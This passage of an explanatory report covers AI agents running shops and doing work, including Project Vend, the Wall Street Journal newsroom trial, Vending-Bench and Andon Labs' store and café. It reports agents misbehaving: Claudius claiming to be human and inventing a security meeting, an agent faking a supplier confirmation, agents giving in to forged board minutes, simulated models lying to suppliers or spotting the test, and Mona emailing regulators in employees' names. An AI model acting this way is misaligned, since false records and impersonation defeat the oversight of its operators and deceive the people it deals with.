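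The result can't be compared with the 19% or the 18%, because it compares two models and includes nobody working without AI. It also comes from a single task with a clear numerical goal, the kind of work that suits AI best. It does show that the choice of model can greatly affect how fast a skilled person works, so a trial that uses last year's model may be a poor guide to this year's.

Agents working alone did less well on a similar kind of problem. In July 2026, METR (2026) tested them on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least time. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour, and that people become better value than the best agents at a budget of at most about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made modest gains. METR noted that a person working with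 an agent might still do much better than either alone.

METR's largest study of the subject covers a whole company, Anthropic. Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, METR examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models, using internal test results, staffing and computing data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. AP (2026) reported simply that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

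The doubling is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's overall range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. Lorica reports that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models.

Measuring a company's results doesn't require anyone to work without AI or guess how long a task would have taken. But a company's pace also depends on its computing power, its staff and its choice of projects, so the researchers had to estimate how much of the change was due to AI. Outsiders can't check that estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

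## Anthropic's AI shopkeeper: the first month and how it was received

In the spring of 2025, while METR was timing developers for its first trial, Anthropic gave an agent a small business to run. The agent had stock, money and customers, and it had to make a profit over several weeks, a much looser goal than finishing one office task. It lost money, and for about a day and a half it claimed to be human. Anthropic published its account on 27 June 2025.

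Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models for safety, set up the shop. In February 2025 it had released *Vending-Bench*, a simulation in which models run a vending machine. Andon's founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, wanted to try the idea with real goods and pitched it to Anthropic, which was already a customer. They liked vending machines partly because people walk past them, so even a badly run one gets some customers. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a June 2026 podcast, they said they built the first version in about three days, mostly by reusing the simulation's code and replacing the simulated parts.

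### What the agent controlled and what people did

The shop was a small fridge in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office, with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 (Petersson later remembered it as 3.5), and the team called it Claudius. According to its instructions, it owned the machine, should make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon's staff would answer questions for free but charge by the hour for physical work.

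Claudius could search the web, send emails, change the checkout prices and talk to customers on Slack, the company's chat system. The shop's full history would not have fitted in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, so Claudius kept notes on things such as its balance and expected cash flow and looked them up later.

People did more for the shop than fill the fridge. The email tool could not send messages to the outside world, so Andon's staff received them and played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. The "bank account" was a number in Andon's database. In *Autonomous Organizations*, a 2025 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Backlund said that Andon checked large purchases and let most of them through, though it would have blocked something like a $6,000 titanium cube. Andon also stopped one of its shop agents from emailing someone at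 MIT to offer up to $1 million for language-processing algorithms for the vending machine.

Claudius decided what to sell and for how much, but people could block anything expensive or public, so it had less autonomy than most headlines suggested. The shop lost money even though people had stopped some of the agents' worst ideas.

### Five weeks of trading

The founders expected Claudius to work like a snack company's buyer, comparing sales and reordering whatever sold best. They had not planned for customers to place orders, but Anthropic's staff did, often for strange things. Petersson had wanted an entrepreneur who might stock an item if five other people also asked for it. Claudius instead behaved like an assistant and tried to get whatever anyone requested.

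Claudius did parts of the job well. When somebody asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. After a customer suggested taking pre-orders for unusual items, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service. It also turned down harmful requests. Lewis-Kraus reported in *What Is Claude?*, his New Yorker article about Anthropic, that staff asked for meth, broadswords and flails, and that Claudius replied, "Medieval weapons aren’t suitable for a vending machine!"

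Claudius struggled with money. After an engineer asked for a tungsten cube, a small block of very dense metal, the cubes became popular around the office. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. Anthropic published a chart of the shop's net worth but no total. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* gives the chart's dates as 13 March to 17 April 2025. Gadget Review's *Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly* puts the loss at about $200 of its initial $1,000. According to Lewis-Kraus, a sale of cubes on one day in April cut the shop's net worth by 17%. If both figures are right, that day could account for most of the loss.

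Discounts also lost the shop money, but more slowly. Claudius offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. A 25% discount turns a sale into a loss unless the normal price is at least a third above cost. For instance, a drink bought for $2.40 and priced at $3 would bring in $2.25. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius said the employee had made an excellent point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

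### Model, tools or customers

Anthropic did not sort the failures by cause, but its account and the founders' interviews allow a rough sorting.

| What went wrong | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|
| Offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind | Model |
| It went on selling Coke Zero at $3 after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to it had the same drink for free | Model |
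| It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit | Model |
| It sold metal cubes for less than they cost | Model, with no tool to catch the error |
| For a time it told customers to pay into a Venmo account that did not exist | Model, in a payment system that Andon had improvised |
| It handed out discount codes and gave away items, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube | Customers' pressure, and a model inclined to agree |
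| It brought back discounts that it had decided to end | Probably poor memory between conversations |

Lewis-Kraus describes the Venmo error differently, saying the shop had cash-flow problems partly because Claudius was sending its own money to the invented account. Anthropic's version is more likely, since the agent's balance existed only in Andon's database and could not be sent to anyone.

Anthropic thought that many of the mistakes very likely came from a lack of scaffolding, such as clearer instructions, better search and a system for tracking customers. These would surely have helped, but a mistake that a tool could have prevented wasn't necessarily caused by the lack of that tool. A checkout that rejected any price below cost would have prevented the loss on the cubes, but Claudius already had a search tool, which it had used well to find chocolate milk, and didn't use it before quoting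 a price.

Petersson gave a similar example from one of Andon's real shops. The agent had about $1,600 in its account and tried to buy five units of one product at about $500 each. When the system rejected the order for lack of funds, the agent bought three and was left with about $100, even though it had all the information it needed to make a better choice.

Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, thought he could get better results by giving an agent short, separate jobs with only the information each one needed. Petersson said that if profit were the aim, he would have the agent keep stocking products that reliably sell and reserve a few slots for experiments. Andon had deliberately kept the simulation's software simple to see how close models were to doing the whole job, and the first shop used the same software. Its results are therefore probably worse than a company trying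 to make money from the same model would have got, but they are a fairer test of how the model works without much help.

The customers were also unusual, because Anthropic's employees began trying to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. When Simon Willison read about the setup, he first thought of gullibility and asked whether the staff could be trusted not to trick the machine. Backlund said that Claudius usually resisted a trick that took one or two messages, but that people who built up a story over ten or more always got it to believe them. The models that Laban and colleagues tested also performed worse in long conversations, even though nobody was trying to deceive them.

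The founders disagreed about how much allowance to make for customers trying to trick the shopkeeper. Petersson thought a shop in an AI company was less realistic than the simulation, since most people using a vending machine don't know or care what runs it. Backlund thought people would try to fool any agent they could chat with. Backlund's point matters more for a business that plans to put an agent in front of the public, and some of the "tricks" were just customers asking for a lower price. Many people wanted the cubes and were willing to pay for them, so a shopkeeper that checked the cost first could have made money on them.

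### Thirty-six hours as a human

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, though no such person worked there. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to look for another restocking service.

Backlund had been answering the AI shopkeeper's formal business messages with very short ones, and the AI complained to Andon's management about unprofessional language. It also said it had phoned the company's main office. When Backlund told it that Andon had no main office, it claimed to have visited in person to sign the contract, at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the television cartoon.

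The claim spread to its other conversations because one agent was handling all of them. On the morning of 1 April, Claudius told customers it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team.

Someone asked whether Claudius's claim to be human was an April Fool's joke. It wasn't, but Claudius soon recorded in its notes a meeting with security that never happened. According to the notes, it learned there that someone had, as a prank, modified it to believe it was human. Claudius gave customers this explanation and went back to normal. Petersson said the episode lasted more than 36 hours. He guessed that the invented meeting had added text to the agent's context that cancelled out what came before, but he stressed that he was no expert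 on this.

Nobody knows why Claudius began to present itself as a person who wore a blazer. Anthropic noted that parts of the setup were deceptive, since Claudius had been told it was using email when its messages went through Slack. That may have contributed, but plenty of software runs on inaccurate descriptions of itself without claiming to be a person.

The invented meeting worries people who study AI safety more than the blazer does. An agent that makes a false statement and then writes a false record to support it is hard to supervise, because supervisors rely on records. Backlund described a plainer case, in which an agent told a customer that an order was on its way when it had not contacted the supplier. When Andon asked for the confirmation, the agent emailed itself a fake one and forwarded it. Backlund hesitated to call this deliberate deception, since the agent seemed to be trying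 to justify something it had already said, but the effect on a shop's owner would be the same. In TheAgentCompany, an agent that couldn't find a person renamed another user to match, which also left a record that looked like success.

### The story as comedy

Most of the press found the month funny. VentureBeat's *Can AI run a physical shop?* called the results "gloriously, hilariously bad" in its headline. Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude stocked a fridge with metal cubes* told readers worried about an AI soon replacing their corner shop that they could "rest easy — at least for the time being".

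The jokes about the shop are mostly accurate, and Anthropic told several of them first. But the most expensive failures were dull mistakes about costs and discounts, while Anthropic reported no loss from the identity episode, which was among the funniest. Humorous accounts also tend to leave out the conditions of the experiment, though Al-Sibai, for one, mentioned that staff had been trying to make the agent misbehave.

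People introduced errors as they retold the story. Museum of Failure's online exhibit *Anthropic Project Vend* wrongly says that the agent controlled a real bank account and emailed the FBI. The email came from Vending-Bench, where a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decided to close its simulated business and then reported the continuing $2 daily fee as cybercrime. The merged story, in which a single agent has real money and breaks down completely, is much more alarming than either original.

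### The story as proof that agents are not ready

The headline of Sherry's Inc. article, *An AI Ran a Vending Machine for a Month*, said the agent had "proved" it couldn't handle passive income. The month did show that this agent, with these tools, could not run this shop at a profit. Anthropic agreed, and wrote that it would not hire Claudius. Backlund had said that any adult could run the simulated business, so the job was not demanding. People were also checking the emails and big purchases, so an agent left entirely alone would probably have done worse, a point critics could make more of than they usually do.

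Their case is weaker when they use the result as evidence about a later period. In February 2026, Landymore's *Vending Machine Run by Claude More of a Disaster Than Previously Known* used Lewis-Kraus's article to argue that Claude was "not quite ready for the real world". Lewis-Kraus had added details, some from a visit in May 2025, after the period in Anthropic's chart, but they concerned the same shop and the same generation of model and did not come from a new test. Landymore did cite a newsroom's later experiment as a second failure, but he left out the second phase of Anthropic's project, which Anthropic had reported two months earlier.

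Vending Times' *AI vending not yet ready for prime time, tests reveal* (2026) then took the story from Landymore's site, Futurism, and reported that Anthropic had "recently conducted" the experiment, although the trading had taken place about ten months earlier. A vending operator would have learned something true about Claude Sonnet 3.7 but might easily have taken it to describe the models Anthropic was selling at the time of the article.

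### The story as a near miss

Anthropic concluded that AI middle managers are "plausibly on the horizon", which surprised many readers. It argued that better scaffolding would fix or reduce many of the failures, that models were improving quickly, and that an AI doesn't have to be perfect for companies to adopt it, as long as it matches people at a lower cost in some cases.

The first two claims were predictions that the month could not confirm, but they have held up fairly well since. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that, with newer models and tools, the shop's loss-making weeks had largely disappeared, and in June 2026 a host of the Latent Space podcast described it as profitable. Petersson said on the same podcast that newer models behave less like assistants who agree to everything.

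Anthropic offered much less support for the claim about cost. Its account gives no figures for the cost of running the model, the hours Andon's staff spent restocking and reading emails, or what a person would have charged to look after one fridge. Without these figures, readers cannot tell whether Claudius was close to competing with a human on cost.

The word "managers" has the least support. Managers deal with staff, and the only staff Claudius dealt with were Andon's. It accused one of them of unprofessional behaviour over some curt messages, invented a colleague, and threatened to replace the whole firm. A company could fix the pricing with a better checkout, but I know of no equally simple fix for these problems.

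Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it sells Claude, and AI companies pay Andon to test their models. Petersson has openly discussed the pressure this puts on a small testing company. That interest casts little doubt on the reported failures, since a company has little reason to invent embarrassing failures of its own product. It is a better reason for caution about the claim that nearly all of them could be fixed.

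### What one run can establish

The experiment involved one agent in one shop, but that was enough to show, by April 2025, that a leading model can spend a day insisting to paying customers that it is human. Anybody deciding whether to leave an agent alone with something valuable may find it useful to know that such a failure can last for a day and a half and end for no reason that the model's makers understand.

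One run is weak evidence of how often such episodes happen. If they occur at random and at a steady rate, seeing one in the 36 days on Anthropic's chart is compatible, using the usual 95% confidence interval, with anything from about one a week to one every four years. A business could not tolerate weekly episodes but might well tolerate one every four years. Anthropic wrote that it would not predict an economy full of agents having identity crises "based on this one example".

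The simulation gives better evidence on this point because Andon can run it repeatedly. All the models in the Vending-Bench paper went off course in some runs, which shows that the problem was common among models of the time, though the simulation had no real customers. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock before a delivery had arrived, concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing, and began demanding proof of a bank transfer.

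One shop also isn't enough to separate the causes. Andon would have needed a second shop with the same model and better software to measure the effect of the tools, and a third in an office where nobody was curious about AI to measure the effect of the customers. The sorting in the table above is an interpretation of what happened, and someone else could reasonably classify a row or two differently.

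The experiment also had no human shopkeeper for comparison. A person would not have invented a payment account and would surely have accepted $100 for a $15 six-pack. But they would also have had to sell $3 drinks next to a fridge full of free ones, to customers who kept asking for discounts, and might not have made much money either.

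## Later AI-run shops: phase two, a newsroom and a street store

Anthropic and Andon Labs kept the office shop open after its first month and changed nearly everything about it. Anthropic reported on this second phase in December 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes Anthropic's chart of weekly results as showing heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October. By then the business had two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

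### Newer models, more rules and an AI chief executive

Claude Sonnet 4 replaced Sonnet 3.7 as the shopkeeper, and Sonnet 4.5 later replaced Sonnet 4. The agent, still called Claudius, also got better tools. It could see what it had paid for every item in stock, browse suppliers' websites and keep records of customers and orders. It could send payment links, so customers paid before it ordered. It still couldn't buy anything without a person checking first.

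Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time of a newly requested product before quoting either. Prices went up and promised waits got longer, but both became realistic. In the first month, Claudius had a search tool but sold metal cubes at a loss without using it, so the rule mattered at least as much as the tool.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved most requests for lenient treatment of customers, refusing more than a hundred and approving about eight times as many. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the whole sale, while a discount costs only part of it. Anthropic suspects that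 the shop started making money despite Cash's involvement.

Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. In one message it told Claudius that the quarter's revenue was $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000, leaving $12,287.25 to go, when the gap was actually $12,350.80. Before Anthropic gave them firmer instructions, the two agents sometimes chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence".

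A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered branded merchandise, and Anthropic judged it a more successful addition. Its stress balls earned a margin of more than 40%, though the shop sold its hats at a steep loss. Clothius even made money on some of the metal cubes after Andon Labs bought a machine to engrave them.

It is unclear how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools, the instructions and the number of agents in overlapping steps, and its chart combines the profits of all the machines. Anthropic had machines in three cities, so it could have given the agent a boss in one city but not in another and compared the results. Its employees had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have raised profits even if the agent had stayed the same. Anthropic doesn't say whether it subtracted the cost of running the models or of Andon's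 staff, who stocked the shelves, when calculating profits.

### Onions and the wrong chief executive

An engineer asked Claudius whether it would agree in advance on a price for a large amount of onions in January. Claudius and Cash supported the idea. Cash found wholesale prices of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound and proposed a contract for 400 pounds at the midpoint, $0.65. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere in January, and one side would pay the other the difference between the market price and the contract price. If onions then cost $0.80 a pound, the shop would owe the engineer $60, and if they cost $0.50, the engineer would owe the shop $60.

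The deal was a bet on the price of onions, which the US Onion Futures Act of 1958 forbids. Another employee pointed this out, and Cash apologised and cancelled the deal. Few human shopkeepers would have known about the law either, but most would have wondered why a snack shop was betting on onion prices.

Claudius also got confused about who was in charge. While employees were voting on a name for the new boss, one of them, Mihir, suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague told Claudius, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for that name, and then suggested changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive of the business, and the people overseeing the project had to step in and install Cash.

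When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. A better pricing tool wouldn't have prevented any of these three mistakes. In each case, a colleague or supervisor noticed the problem and stopped it.

### Seventy journalists

By late 2025, Anthropic's staff had lost interest in tricking the shopkeeper, so the company offered it to journalists. In *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), the Wall Street Journal reporter Joanna Stern described a three-week trial in the paper's newsroom. The newsroom got a cabinet, a fridge and an agent with $1,000, and Stern restocked the shelves. She tried two versions of the agent. One ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model from the first shop, and needed a person's approval for every purchase. The other ran on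 Sonnet 4.5, had Cash as its boss, and could place orders of up to $80 by itself.

The older version was strict while only a few people could message it. It refused to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions" and turned down requests for cigarettes and underwear. Then Stern let nearly 70 journalists into the chat. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a two-hour event at which everything would be free. Rob Barry, the head of data journalism, then accused it of breaking a company rule he had made up about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. He demanded that it stop charging for goods, and Claudius cut every price to zero.

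Claudius also bought the PlayStation, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them away. It ended more than $1,000 in the red, though Stern's team returned the PlayStation. Stern said she approved purchases for that version, so these orders must have got past her too, and human approval does little if the approver is enjoying the agent's mistakes.

The newer version resisted for longer. It ended the free promotion and rejected requests for lower prices. Long came back with forged documents, including minutes of a board meeting that suspended Cash's powers and stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius warned Cash that the minutes looked fabricated, and Cash told it to accept nothing without confirmation from named people. After the two agents discussed it further, Cash accepted the board's decision anyway, and everything was free again.

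Unlike a month of sales to ordinary customers, the newsroom test measured how much one determined person could take from the agent, which turned out to be everything in the machine. The second version's failure is the more useful finding, because the agents had already identified the fraud and still gave in, so better fraud detection wouldn't have been enough. Software that refused a price of zero would have stopped both giveaways, but it would also have taken some decisions away from the agent.

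Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius broke down because its context window had filled up with conversations. But the paper on *Vending-Bench*, Andon's own simulation, found no clear link between breakdowns and when the window filled up, though it tested older models with much smaller windows. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that ran the project, also said that the shopkeeper had fewer safeguards than the Claude models the public uses.

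The test is a poor guide to how often an agent would be cheated in practice. Anthropic had invited the journalists to attack the agent, and they risked nothing, while an employee who forged board minutes at a real company could lose their job. But an agent in a large business might talk to thousands of people, and it would take only a few as patient as Long to cheat it.

Wilkins, in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, presented the episode as a counterexample for readers who still thought AI was ready to revolutionise the economy. The headline attributes the PlayStation and fish purchases to the new model, but in Stern's account the older version made them. The new model's failure was less colourful but is better evidence about the models on sale at the time.

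### A simulated year of shopkeeping

One shop can have a lucky or unlucky month, so Andon Labs also tests models in Vending-Bench, where every model runs the same simulated business. In the original version, from February 2025, an agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to find wholesalers, email them orders and keep a 12-slot machine stocked. GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies. A formula started from each product's normal daily sales and adjusted them for weekday, season, weather, variety and how far the price was from normal. For example, if a product's sales fall by 1.5% for every 1% rise in price, charging 20% above the normal price cuts sales by about 30%.

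The score was the business's net worth, counting cash in hand, cash in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,217.93 over five runs and o3-mini averaged $906.86. One person who had never seen the task played for five hours and finished with $844.05.

That human baseline is weak evidence both for and against the models. It comes from one person, who got through only 67 simulated days, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 102 days on average before it stalled. But the person avoided the disasters that every model had, and Claude's worst run sold nothing. The scoring also made the models look more successful than they were. Only one of the ten runs by the two best models ended with more cash than the agent had started with, because much of the net worth was unsold stock.

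Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version that scores agents only on their bank balance after a full year. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The scores below are averages over several runs. The September figures come from the *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard and from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The November figures come from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a post by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

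| Model | Reported | Balance after one simulated year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $9,235 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | September 2026 | $8,018 |
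| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | $5,422 |

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page gives Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year, nearly four times the best score. The figure is a calculation of what is possible in the simulation, and no person is reported to have earned it. Still, it suggests that the best models run the business competently but miss most of the available money.

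### Why simulated profits don't carry over

Every model in the table made money in the simulation, while Andon's real shop and café have both lost money. One reason is that the simulated business is much easier to run. A formula generates the customers, so there is no risk that nobody will come in. The only fixed cost is $2 a day. Gemini 4 Carbon's profit is about $44 a day, less than a San Francisco shop assistant earns in half a shift.

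The balance also excludes the cost of running the model. Andon put that cost at $810 per simulated year for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Deducting it would shrink Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381. An agent running a real shop also has to deal with staff, phone calls and camera images.

Some of the simulated profit comes from conduct that would be risky in a real business. On day 6 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda but told a new supplier it was paying $1.00, a price its old supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the lower price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't been charged for, and Grok 4.7 refused most requests for refunds. A real wholesaler might ask to see an invoice, and a real customer could complain to their bank or leave a bad review. Under the agent's instructions, only its final bank balance counts, which gives it a reason to behave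 this way. Lying isn't necessary for a high score, though, because GPT-6 Astra got one and Andon never caught it lying.

Some models also recognise the test. Claude Fable 5.2 remembered reading in the Vending-Bench paper that every product has a normal price and a fixed sensitivity to price changes. It suspected that complaining customers and failing suppliers were traps. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon thinks this caution explains only part of its low ranking. Its suspicions were partly correct, since the simulation does contain suppliers who cheat. Its score therefore reflects both its business skill and its guesses about the test.

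### Andon Market in San Francisco

Andon Labs opened a shop on Union Street in San Francisco in April 2026. It signed a three-year lease and gave $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit to Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna chose the brand, prices, opening hours and stock, which includes books, candles, prints, games and branded goods. It also commissioned a mural and hired the staff. Andon formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's income depends on the agent alone.

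*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that Luna had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The record suggests Luna was lenient, not ruthless as the headline implies. It had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. For months it gave the employee warnings and extra training and took no further action. Eventually people at Andon told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* adds that Luna first proposed a formal warning and only later recommended dismissal, which Andon's staff reviewed and carried out.

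The employee had also gone out to buy snacks on the company card after Luna withdrew its permission. On another occasion Luna told them to "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, thought Andon's people had led Luna to its decision. He also reported that Luna was too quick to recommend a possibly underqualified replacement who had missed their first interview. Lukas Petersson, Andon's co-founder, said a human boss would probably have fired the late employee much sooner.

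Luna's handling of facts was just as uneven. Moneywise reports that Luna told an NBC interviewer why a particular tea suited the shop, which doesn't sell tea. Minutes later, Luna emailed a correction and admitted that it tends to make up plausible details under pressure in conversation. Although it came after the interview, the unprompted correction was an improvement on Claudius, which had invented a meeting to explain its errors.

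By the time of the firing, the shop's balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,200. In September a reporter from the local news site SFGate put it at about $60,000, in an article that Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes. Some of the money spent must have gone on opening costs such as the mural and the first stock, but the reporter wrote that sales were far below the cost of running the model.

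The SFGate reporter found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon and its goods of little use. To buy a soda, the reporter had to pick up a telephone and ask Luna for it, even though a clerk was standing at the counter. Luna misheard the brand name, Olipop, as "lollipop". The reporter concluded that an experiment in which people still approve the agent's decisions wasn't set up to yield proper results.

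That clerk, Felix Carson, gave IEEE Spectrum a kinder account in the same month. He called Luna a "decent manager" who was flexible about time off, but said it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. Luna kept track of deliveries and wrote to suppliers, but it repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a dropped coaster and asked him to pick it up. When it told him to check something in the back, he sometimes ignored it so as not to leave the shop unattended. The shop therefore depended on Carson knowing when to ignore instructions. In the first hour of his shift, two customers came in and neither bought anything.

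### The café in Stockholm

Andon's café in Stockholm opened the same month, run by a Google Gemini model called Mona with a budget of about $21,000. Mona turned the lease into a list of tasks, arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, advertised jobs and hired two baristas. It seems to have done these long, varied tasks well. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports sales of 44,000 kronor, about $4,700, in the first two weeks. Mona also sold 300 coffees in advance for $952 to a customer who wanted to give them away, and charged a start-up $317 to name a pastry after it.

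Daily operations at the café went worse. Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders, one of which brought a barista in at 5 a.m. on his day off. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It also emailed city regulators in the names of two employees. This was a more serious failure than the egg order, because an official who relied on those emails would have been deceived about who was responsible.

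Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson, an Andon employee, blamed the limited context window, saying that Mona forgot old orders once they dropped out of it. By then the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, though Andon hoped that much of the spending was a one-off cost of opening. Landymore's headline described Mona as driving the café out of business, while a PYMNTS headline three days later described business as booming. Landymore focused mainly on spending and PYMNTS mainly on sales, and neither had more than about a month of trading to go on.

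The café's later results are closer to Landymore's version. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. Even at $10 a sale, fewer than ten sales bring in less than $100 a day, compared with about $330 a day in the first fortnight, when the café was new and in the news.

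Neither business has a human-run equivalent for comparison, and many new shops and cafés lose money in their first months. But the owner of a café with ten customers a day would normally cut its hours or close it rather than pay a human manager more than it takes in. An experiment can stay open at such a loss because its sponsor gets something other than profit from it.

### Who gains from a failing shop

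Andon Labs gets publicity, and Barmann described the San Francisco store as having no clear purpose beyond marketing the company. He admitted that his writing about the store helped with that. In September 2026, as the SFGate article was circulating, Andon opened a waiting list for Pion, a product that lets other people hand a business over to Andon's agents.

That interest is a reason to be wary of how Andon chooses its stories, since a firing or a box of rubber gloves attracts more attention than a correctly filed permit. It is a weaker reason to doubt the losses, because a company selling software to run businesses would presumably prefer to report a profit. The store's screens also show its sales to anyone who walks in.

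Andon Labs' newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, involves no rent or staff. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google invent online businesses and run them for real customers. In early December 2026, the 15 businesses on display had made 12 sales and lost about $2,700 in total. The biggest loser, which sells funeral programmes, was down $503. Most new online shops would have poor results this early, but the figures fit the pattern of the store and the café, in which agents can set up a business quickly but then have trouble finding customers.

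### Which weaknesses faded

Claudius almost stopped selling below cost in phase two, once it could see what it had paid and had to check before quoting a price. Agents also got better at long tasks. Setting up the café took weeks of forms, emails and interviews, whereas an agent from early 2025 often lost track of its task in the much simpler simulated business. No later account of these shops describes an agent insisting for a day and a half that it is a person.

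The agents' habit of giving in to persistent people lasted longer. It ruined the newsroom shop even with a newer model and a boss to say no, and a milder form of it kept an employee in a job after 17 late arrivals. Forgetting has also persisted, as with Luna's lost handbook and Mona's repeat orders. Companies can build better memory for their agents, and probably will, but it is harder to see what tool would have helped Luna learn that people on Union Street didn't want what it stocked.

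These conclusions are tied to particular models. Luna was still running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August 2026, and nobody has published the results of a street shop run by GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon. In the simulation, those two models earned about twice as much as Claude Opus 4.6. A stronger model might also fail in the opposite way from the shopkeepers at Anthropic and the Journal, which gave too much away. Several of the newer models in the simulation cheated suppliers and refused refunds. Petersson told Inc. that developers are increasingly training models to be ruthless in pursuing goals, and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them.

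## Tests on paid freelance projects and on a research institute's own work

The Remote Labor Index tests whether a client who paid a professional for a piece of computer work would have accepted an AI agent's version instead. This is narrower than the test of running a shop, where losses are hard to interpret because they can come from the location or customers' tastes as well as the manager. Mazeika and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, built the index. Its best score has risen from the 2.5% that critics quote to 15.8%. In the autumn of 2026, Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own employees' work, and no model met the standard it sets for staff.

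### Work that clients had already paid for

Most of the projects come from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The researchers recruited 358 of them, who had finished an average of 89 jobs on the site, and paid them about $41 for each sample of past work. They collected 550 projects this way and discarded any that lacked necessary files or that judges could not open in a web browser. After adding a few dozen from other sources, they had 240.

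The professionals reported their own prices and working hours. The median project cost $200 and took 11.5 hours. A few very large jobs, of up to $22,500 and 450 hours, raise the averages to $632.60 and 28.9 hours. The 95% of projects with a known price are worth $143,991 in total.

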